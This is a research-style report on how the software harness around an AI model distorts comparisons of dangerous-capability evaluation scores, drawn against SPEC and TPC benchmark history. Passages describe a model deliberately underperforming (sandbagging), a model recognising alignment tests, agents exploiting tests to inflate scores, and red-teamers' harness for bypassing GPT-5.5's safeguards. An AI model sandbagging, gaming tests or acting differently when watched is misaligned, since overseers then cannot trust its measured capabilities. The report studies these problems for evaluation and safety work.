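# Controlling for the harness when comparing AI models' dangerous capabilities: lessons from CPU and database benchmarking

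## What a harness is and how it confounds comparisons of models

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators run these tests on new models, mainly in cyberattack, in biology and chemistry, and in long tasks done without human help. People use the scores to compare a new model with its predecessor, or one company's model with another's. But the scores can also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and ends the session. Two models tested in different harnesses can therefore get different scores for reasons that have little to do with the models. Makers of processors and databases had much the same problem in the 1980s, and in 1988 they set up two organisations to deal with it.

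Unlike ordinary tests of skill, dangerous capability evaluations are meant to establish what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cyber tests are mostly practical exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in an isolated target system. Biology tests often involve people. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. For autonomous work, the research non-profit METR estimates a "time horizon", which is the length of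 task, measured by how long a human takes, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability.

Evaluation results inform decisions by developers and governments. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and OpenAI trained it to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tracks cyber progress to inform how governments prepare. Much of this depends on comparing models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside cyber evaluation, reports that success rates on one test suite rose from 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for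 GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Reading those figures as improvement in the model itself assumes that the software around the two models favoured neither.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. To make it act, engineers wrap it in software, called a harness, that turns some of its output into actions and feeds the results back. The model and harness together make an agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory, retries and validators among the harness's parts, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds the rules for when execution may stop. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold", but usage is unsettled, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent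 Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records what happened and grades it. In this report, "harness" on its own means the agent harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, notes on file permissions, network access and the working directory, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something, such as a shell command. The harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model returns a final message.

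The prompt keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one query. Codex therefore compacts the history once it passes a threshold, replacing it with a shorter version.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loop in the notation of control theory. The full state of the run at step *t* is *s*ₜ, which includes the context and any stored memory. The model receives only *c*(*s*ₜ), the part of the state that the harness has put into the context, and from that it generates an action *a*ₜ. The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the harness combines *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ into the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁. Because *c* is part of the harness, the harness determines what information from step 3 the model still has at step 40.

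An invented cyber task makes this concrete. A practice server runs a small web shop with a security flaw. Somewhere on the server is a file containing a secret string, and the model passes if it submits that string. Harness choices could decide the outcome at eight points:

1. The opening prompt may say that the server is a practice target and that the model has permission to attack it. With a bare instruction to break in, the model may refuse, and it scores zero whatever its skill.
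2. With a browser among its tools, the model can log in to the shop as a customer would. With only a command line, it has to build each web request by hand.
3. Its first command is a scan of the server that takes three minutes. A harness with a one-minute limit cuts the scan off and returns nothing, and the model goes on as if the server were down.
4. The source of the shop's main page runs to 40,000 characters. If the harness passes on only the first 10,000, a revealing comment near the bottom never reaches the model.
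5. The model leaves a bracket out of a tool call. One harness sends back an error message, and the model corrects the call. Another ends the run there.
6. By round 30 the context is nearly full. The model found a password in round 12. A good summary keeps the password, a crude one loses it, and a harness that does no trimming stops altogether.
7. In round 35 the model writes that it has found a promising flaw and describes its next step, but makes no tool call. In a loop like the one in Codex, that ends the turn. A harness for unattended runs could reply with an instruction to carry on.
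8. The model submits a string that turns out to be a decoy. The harness either reports the error and allows another try or records a failure.

Evaluators have met several of these in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges (simulated networks for attack exercises) when the harness used compaction. It also warns that a model may finish a task in a harness that keeps state and retries failed actions, yet never complete it in a simpler harness. Token limits also matter. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Once AISI lifted the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

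That cap is part of the budget, which is the tokens, attempts, steps, time and money that a model may use on a task. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, harness design, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). When the setup makes a model score below what it could reach, the result is under-elicitation. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when the claim is about capability. AISI accepts some under-elicitation on purpose. It says openly that its token cap and simple harness understate what models can do, but they keep results comparable over time. AISI also includes the budget in its claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks of the kind in the suite that take human experts 16 minutes.

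### Why 62% against 56% settles nothing

Suppose model A scores 62% on a set of cyber tasks and model B scores 56%. Model A ran in its maker's own harness, which engineers had spent months refining around that model. Model B ran in a plain harness with a command line, a short prompt and no compaction. These scores don't establish that A is the more capable attacker, because the model and the harness both differed and the gap could come from either or both. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the effect being studied is mixed with the effect of something else that varied at the same time.

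A little algebra shows what is missing. Write *S*(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H. The six-point gap is then

*S*(A, maker's) − *S*(B, plain) = [*S*(A, maker's) − *S*(A, plain)] + [*S*(A, plain) − *S*(B, plain)].

The left-hand bracket is the number of points A gains from the maker's harness, and the right-hand bracket is A's lead over B when both run in the plain harness. They add up to six points, but their separate sizes depend on *S*(A, plain), which nobody measured. If A gains more than six points from the maker's harness, B is ahead in the plain one. A gain of that size would not be unusual. Zhang and colleagues list differences between harnesses for the same model that range from about two points to nearly 48 on coding benchmarks.

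Repeating each test a hundred times would measure the six-point gap more precisely, but it would not show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues argue that adding more benchmarks would not average the problem away either, since there is no reason to expect harness effects to cancel out.

Running A in the plain harness would supply the missing number and greatly improve the comparison, but the plain harness might still suit one model better than the other. Compaction helped GPT-5.5, but Anthropic found it insufficient for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks and had to clear the context completely, with a handoff note so the next agent could pick up the work. Even two models that both run in Codex can start from different prompts because, as Bolin explains, Codex comes with instructions written for particular models.

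A shared harness can also contain a fault that only one model happens to avoid. The software company Arize says that an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, was about to report a substantial gain by a newer model when he read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add a limit to its database queries, which avoided a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. This is a secondhand account of one engineer's experience, but it shows why using the same harness for every model isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

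With dangerous capabilities, the more worrying mistake may be to underestimate model B. If the people deciding on its release take 56% as the limit of what B can do, they may release it with lighter safeguards than it needs, and an attacker doesn't have to use the plain harness. OpenAI reports that AISI's testers used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards.

### SPEC, the TPC and the disorder before them

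Computer buyers in the 1980s had many performance figures but little way to compare them. Vendors quoted MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, although one instruction did far more work on some designs than on others. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* likened comparing MIPS figures to comparing Latin and Greek. Vendors also quoted results on small test programs such as Dhrystone, from 1984. Nobody controlled the source code of these programs, they fitted into a processor's small fast memory, and compilers could easily inflate their scores. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and it may leave out work that has no effect on the result. SPEC's documentation gives the extreme case of a test that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. One compiler comes out a billion times faster than another on this test because it skips the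 loop.

In October 1988, Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems, Sun and the trade paper *E.E. Times* founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body for shared benchmarks. SPEC chose real application programs over toy ones and gave every vendor the same source code. A system's score on a program is the time a reference machine took to run it divided by the time the system takes. In SPEC's current suite, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello, so a system that takes 2,956 seconds scores about 12.7. If a better compiler cut that system's running time by a tenth, its score would rise to about 14.1 on the same processor.

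SPEC intends the 52 benchmarks in its new CPU suite to test a system's processor, memory hierarchy and compilers (SPEC, 2026). The hardware site ServeTheHome calls SPEC CPU as much a benchmark of compilers as of hardware. Distributing the tests as ready-made programs would remove the compiler from the comparison, but everyone would have to run whatever machine code those programs contained. SPEC kept the compiler and wrote rules for its use, with separate scores for two levels of compiler effort.

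Database benchmarking was also poorly controlled. Vendors advertised how many transactions their systems could process per second, where a transaction was a small update such as a cash machine withdrawal. From the mid-1980s, many based these claims on TP1, a test that began inside IBM and later entered the public domain. According to Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, TP1 inflated the figures by leaving out the network and the users at their terminals. It was also so loosely defined and unsupervised that vendors could run more or less what they liked.

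Jim Gray, a database researcher then at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a stricter test called DebitCredit. He and two dozen colleagues described it in *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power*, under the byline Anon et al. (1985), and the trade magazine Datamation (1985) carried a short version on 1 April. DeWitt and Levine, in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, recall that Gray wanted the joke byline to protect co-authors who had supplied results from their companies' products. The test was based on a real purchase in 1973, when a bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online at 100 transactions per second and received two bids, one for $5 million and one for $25 million.

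Each DebitCredit transaction reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the account, teller and branch records, adds a line to a history file and replies. Much of the benchmark's value came from its rules. Ninety-five per cent of transactions had to finish in under a second. The database had to grow in proportion to the speed a vendor claimed, which stopped vendors from shrinking it until it fitted in memory. Vendors also had to report the five-year cost of their hardware and software alongside the speed. The first results, with the systems' names withheld, ranged from 400 transactions per second, at $40,000 per transaction per second, to one transaction per second at $400,000.

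Customers rarely came near such numbers, typically reporting three to five times the cost and a fraction of the speed. Anon suspected that vendors' systems were "perfectly tuned" while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all. The proposal did not standardize vendors' claims, because no organization enforced it. Vendors went on quoting TP1, and according to Shanley they often deleted key requirements of DebitCredit to improve their results. Some disclosed their changes. Tandem's report *A Benchmark of NonStop SQL on the Debit Credit Transaction*, which claims up to 208 transactions per second on 32 processors, has a section on its departures from the standard. A reader could allow for those departures, but still could not compare the figure with that of a rival that had departed in other ways.

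On 10 August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The TPC released its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. TPC-A built on the earlier DebitCredit benchmark, kept the network and the users in the test, and added the terminals to the system's price. A TPC-A result therefore described a complete system that somebody could buy, including the database software and its configuration.

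A harness affects a model's score much as a compiler or database configuration affects a machine's benchmark result. In each case the published number measures a combination, but buyers and officials tend to credit it to the machine or the model alone, and a skilled engineer can raise it without changing either. The analogy is imperfect because a compiler changes how fast a SPEC program runs, but the program must still produce the right answer, whereas a harness can determine whether a model reaches the answer at all.

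## Deciding what the comparison has to show

"Which model is more dangerous?" can mean several things. A company choosing safeguards for model A needs to know how much a determined attacker could get out of it. A government tracking progress across the industry needs to know whether A is more capable than B when both get the same help. A regulator looking at products already on sale may care most about whether A's refusals and monitoring withstand attack. These questions need different tests, which may rank the models differently.

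### Three claims and their setups

In its playbook for third-party evaluators, OpenAI separates three claims and pairs each with a suitable harness and the evidence that evaluators should publish.

*Capability under strong elicitation* is the claim that a system can complete a certain kind of task when evaluators try to draw out its best credible performance. Evaluators use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. They must also describe the setup and the effort put into it, and explain why it is a good stand-in for the use they are worried about. Success under these conditions is strong evidence that the capability exists, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better harness or more tokens might have changed the result. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%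 and was still rising at the higher budget. In such cases, OpenAI advises describing the score as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling.

In a *controlled comparison*, the claim is that system A outperforms system B under the same conditions. Evaluators fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and run both systems in one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand. They should publish these choices along with the cost and known limitations. OpenAI's example is METR's work on time horizons, which uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a few reusable harnesses for each batch of estimates. When METR moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models. The drawback of this consistency, as with AISI's deliberately simple harness, is that the scores may understate how dangerous both models are.

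*Safeguard robustness* is the claim that the protections around a system can withstand a particular kind of attacker. The harness is part of the attack in this case. AISI's testers built a custom harness against GPT-5.5 that inserted a reusable pattern for bypassing the safeguards and kept it in place across turns. A test with simple prompts would have supported a claim only about attacks of that kind. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more budget than any real attacker can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. Evaluators therefore need to say which safeguards were on, how they attacked them, and how much they could spend.

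A model's refusal to attack the practice server is a problem in a capability test, because it hides what the model can do, but in a safeguard test it may be the behaviour the developer hoped for. Evaluators who mix the two tests can't tell from the score how capable the model is or how well its safeguards work.

Some invented figures for models A and B show how the ranking can change:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
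|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in a shared harness, refusals removed | 58% | 54% |
| Tasks solved in each model's best harness, refusals removed | 66% | 71% |
| Tasks that expert attackers complete with the product's safeguards on | 31% | 12% |

Model A is slightly ahead when both models run in the shared harness. Model B is ahead once engineers have tuned a harness for each model, so B would be the greater worry if thieves stole both sets of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A is easier to misuse as a product. All three results could be correct, so it would be wrong to report any one of them as the overall danger of the two models. OpenAI recommends labelling results from separately tuned harnesses as comparisons of systems or of strong elicitation, because each model has had a different setup.

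### Bounding an attacker and bounding the model

A developer deciding on safeguards usually wants the test to give an upper limit on how dangerous the model will be in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two such limits. Human-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper limit on what a person could achieve by building a harness for the model, fine-tuning it or otherwise working on it. Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to set an upper limit on what the model might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not.

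Both work by substitution. For the human limit, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for real attackers, and the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research treats this as a fairly simple comparison of labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists and is more skilled. But it can't match everyone who works on open models, and their methods keep improving. Redwood Research proposes repeating the test as methods advance. That works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can't respond to a worse result by withdrawing weights that are already public.

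The other limit is harder to establish, because the substitute has to be a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the original might. One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse. This should remove ordinary reluctance, but it may not remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) if the model holds back only on a few strategically important tasks. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so.

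In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. Collusion between AI systems is one of the test tasks, and the model does badly at it. The developer still can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because if the model was holding back only on collusion, training on the other five tasks would not have corrected that.

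The playbook describes a test of how GPT-5.5, a recent model, behaves when it has a reason to do badly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, led the model to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developers to remove the knowledge behind them. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. This makes the correct answers less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may act differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

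Harness engineering therefore addresses only part of the problem of comparing A and B. Better tools and memory help a red team get closer to what a human attacker could do, but they do little about a model that deliberately fails. If A performs as well as it can and B deliberately does worse, B will look safer even when the harnesses are perfectly matched.

### Where the tested system ends

The TPC faced a related choice early on. In August 1990, after a long argument, the council added TPC-B, which used the same banking transaction as TPC-A but left out the terminals and the network. Companies that sold servers or database software wanted this benchmark, arguing that their customers bought only part of a system and that a test of that part would represent those customers better.

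Shanley records three objections. With no network or users to serve, the machine would have less to do, and its transaction rate would be artificially high. The price would also be artificially low because it would exclude the network and terminals. Finally, both benchmarks reported results in transactions per second ("tps"), so buyers and journalists would confuse them.

The price objection concerns the cost of terminals. TPC-A required ten terminals for every transaction per second, so the price of a system rated at 100 transactions per second had to include 1,000 terminals. At a hypothetical $300 each, the terminals alone would add $3,000 to the cost of each transaction per second. TPC-B excludes this cost, although the server is the same.

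The published results can't show how much the boundary alone affected the scores, because they come from different tests run at different times. The first results do fit the critics' account. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per transaction per second. The first TPC-B result, about a year later, was 103 at $4,167, about three times the speed at a sixth of the unit cost. But Shanley says that early results were usually far from optimised, and the record speed was higher for TPC-A (3,692) than for TPC-B (2,025). To isolate the boundary's effect, somebody would have to run the same machine under both benchmarks with the same care.

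Neither boundary was wrong. A bank buying a whole system, including terminals, would want TPC-A, while a bank that already had terminals and needed a faster server might learn more from TPC-B. AI evaluators also have to choose a boundary: they can test a model alone, a model in a harness, a product with its safeguards, or a person working with any of these. Of the two biology studies that CSIS describes, one assessed a written protocol and the other assessed the laboratory work itself. "Success rate" can be as ambiguous as "tps" was, so a comparison needs the same boundary on both sides as well as the same harness.

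### Who gains from a high score

High scores helped database vendors sell systems, so vendors spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on TPC tests, sometimes millions, and several built advertising campaigns on the results. The record TPC-A result was 111 times the first, which Shanley attributes partly to better hardware and software and partly to vendors learning benchmark tactics from one another. Because vendors were already trying to raise their scores, the people who wrote the rules did not have to require effort and could concentrate on restraint. After a dispute over an Oracle database feature, the TPC banned benchmark specials, which are optimisations that raise the score without a matching benefit in real use.

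A developer can benefit from a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each category of risk it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for Critical, the framework requires it to halt further development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026)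 puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

A simple model shows when a developer would want a lower score. Suppose each point is worth *v* to the developer in reputation and sales, and reaching a threshold *T* brings a one-off cost *C*. With full effort the model would score *s*, which is above *T*. Stopping just short of the threshold gives up about *v*(*s* − *T*) and saves *C*, so the developer gains from a weak test whenever

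*C* > *v*(*s* − *T*).

Suppose that reaching a threshold score of 60 costs a model's maker $20 million, and that each point is worth $1 million. A model that would score 65 is worth more to its maker with a score just under 60, because the maker gives up about $5 million to save $20 million. If the model would score 90, the maker would give up about $30 million to save the same amount, so it would rather publish the higher score. On these assumptions, the temptation to lower the score is greatest just above the threshold, where a modest change of harness could also be enough to bring the score below it. Real decisions are less mechanical, because OpenAI's advisers weigh test scores alongside other evidence, and a company that hides a dangerous capability may face consequences later.

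Weak elicitation lets a developer keep a model's score under a threshold without making a false statement. The developer can leave out compaction, set a low token limit and report the score accurately. Weak elicitation can also be unintentional. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it was now tracking such gaps. The disclosure counts in its favour, but a reader who saw only the scores could not have known whether the tests were weak because of haste or because the developer wanted to stay under the threshold.

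So the rules for these tests need to set a minimum level of effort as well as limits on tuning. METR proposed such a minimum in its guidelines for capability elicitation. Evaluators should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. The harness should let it reason before acting, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context window. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the highest-scoring one counts. Evaluators should repair failures that have nothing to do with capability, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and they must not lower the total through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet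 carried out a full evaluation this way. Their direction still seems right, and a processor vendor would have done most of this without being asked.

The argument assumes that high scores hurt developers, but in cybersecurity they may also attract customers who want a model to find flaws in their own code. OpenAI's announcement about Astra reported significant advances in coding and cybersecurity and said that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. The same announcement could appeal to customers and worry officials. OpenAI also published the finding promptly, despite the costs it brought. That counts against the simple prediction that developers will keep scores below a threshold, though a single case can't show whether the framework worked or the publicity made up for the costs.

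Where a high score is welcome, the older concern about inflated scores still applies. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests. A developer may even want a high score from a carefully tuned harness to show customers and a low score from a plain harness for the safety decision. METR's rule that the best version counts would close this gap if evaluators applied it across departments, so that the safety test had to use a harness at least as good as any used for a product launch.

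### What developers' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies provisions on capability elicitation in the policies of seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The provisions differ considerably in how much they require.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most specific of the current three. It says that tests should approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could extract. It calls for the most capable system settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do the same. OpenAI still regards a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats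 this and adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This weakens the incentive to test poorly in the simple model above, since a poor test no longer guarantees that the model will be treated as below the threshold. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its wording on elicitation may change.

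Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is looser. Google says it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (scaffolding is another word for the harness) to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. That is the right target for a claim about misuse, but "appropriate" leaves Google to decide how much work is enough. The framework acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing risk, so it calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, because Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to automate that work. In that area, Google may also use evidence of its own progress.

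Anthropic has moved from numbers to general principles. The 2023 version of its policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a duty to match the expected efforts of attackers, explaining that specific methods can go out of date. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still had a detailed criterion, which was met only if researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's failed to get sufficiently useful results from the model. The researchers had to test a version of the model without safety training that could hide a capability, consider what harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add, and do at least some basic fine-tuning themselves.

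The version that took effect in July 2026 does not include that criterion. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework under California's AI safety law, so the policy is not its only account of how it assesses risk. But as a public standard for elicitation, the newer text gives outsiders much less to check.

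The consequences of a high score at Anthropic have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has presented its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Weaker consequences give a developer less reason to want a low score, so the loss of the elicitation rule may matter less than it would have under the original policy. It still matters for comparing an Anthropic model with a rival's, because the comparison depends on how hard each company tried to elicit its model's capabilities.

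All three companies also allow for comparisons with rivals when they decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm this rigorously, say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor. Google considers whether other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic requires a comparison with competitors' capabilities and protections if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others already impose a high level of risk. A developer making such a comparison can benefit if its own model scores low and its rival's scores high, and none of these provisions specifies the harness in which either model should run.

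## How far the harness moves the score

These provisions leave the choice of harness open, which matters more the further a change of harness can move a score. Several research groups measured this in 2026 by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. Some models' scores hardly moved, while others moved by more than 25 points. Much of the disagreement between the groups' results comes from their choice of models, harnesses and tasks.

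### Three harnesses on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The design called for each model to make three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

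The simplest harness, ReAct, is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reasons again. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model plans, carries out the plan, and then judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a full plan without using any tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap between its best and worst harness. On Level 2 it answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 points. The gap was 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

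Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The Claude models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap. Starace concludes that better models won't necessarily make the harness less important.

The 28-point gap is uncertain because the 84% score excludes 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in planner-actor-rater. During the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its software library could not read, which spoiled those attempts. Counting them all as failures would lower the score to 70% and the gap to 14 points, and counting them all as successes would raise the gap to 31. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level are incomplete, all involving Claude models, so the results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are more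 reliable.

The harnesses also had different tools, although Starace had planned to give all three the same set. ReAct had a web browser, while planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had the same search tool and text editor. The Level 2 gap between those two was 1 point for Opus, about 4 for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. So Opus did badly only in ReAct, which also had no separate planning step, and we can't tell from the study whether the tools or the lack of that step mattered.

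This cleaner comparison also weakens the case against Starace's prediction. Among the Claude models, the gap between the two harnesses with equal tools shrinks from 26 points to 4 and then to 1 as the models get stronger. Three models from one company are too few to establish a rule, but the unequal tools may explain much of the prediction's failure.

Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, although the registered plan had it on. This treats the models equally, but it makes the results a poorer guide to models that reason before they answer, because those models may gain less from a harness that makes them plan.

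### Can the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the choice of model does.

Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs and additions to real software, the top six models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Switching from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On another leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one.

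These figures show that large gaps exist, but not how common they are or what causes them. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, different teams built the public harnesses with different engineering budgets, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once. The examples also aren't a random sample of harness changes. Comparing the gaps with the spread among the top six models makes them look larger, because the leaders on a benchmark tend to score close together.

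Their own experiment is better evidence. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, and ran every combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried after errors. The full harness added self-checks at every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The average scores were:

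| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model did.

That ratio reflects the researchers' choice of models and harnesses as much as the effect of the harnesses themselves. They chose three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, and they made the minimal harness deliberately bare. If they had kept the same harnesses but added a fourth model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in each one, the variance between models would have been about four times the variance between harnesses.

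The models' ranking also depended on the harness. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts. The other three involve larger leads. For example, GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness but led it by 5 in the full one.

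The gain from better harnesses looks real, because it appeared for all three models in both runs and there is a likely explanation in the logs. With the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had not tested anything. A minimal harness could therefore make a dangerous capability evaluation understate what a model can do. In this experiment, it lowered each model's score by roughly 10 points.

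### What a rerun changes

A model doesn't solve the same tasks each time it runs, so two harnesses can get different scores by chance. Liu and Han (2026) designed *What Does a Harness Buy?* around this problem. They ran seven models in three harnesses that developers already use, and reran every model in at least one of them with nothing changed. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file-editing tools and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens its history.

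On SWE-bench Verified, all seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour. Four models also attempted the other 447. Liu and Han blocked web access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts.

Each of the three harnesses scored highest on some models, and their averages over all seven models on the hard tasks were within 1.5 points of one another. The larger set had enough tasks for Liu and Han to rule out, at 90% confidence, a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model. Averaged over four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though one sends the model about 20 times as much text in standing instructions and tool descriptions.

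They also counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail from one run to another. On the hard set, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. A model also edited much the same files after a change of harness as it did after a rerun.

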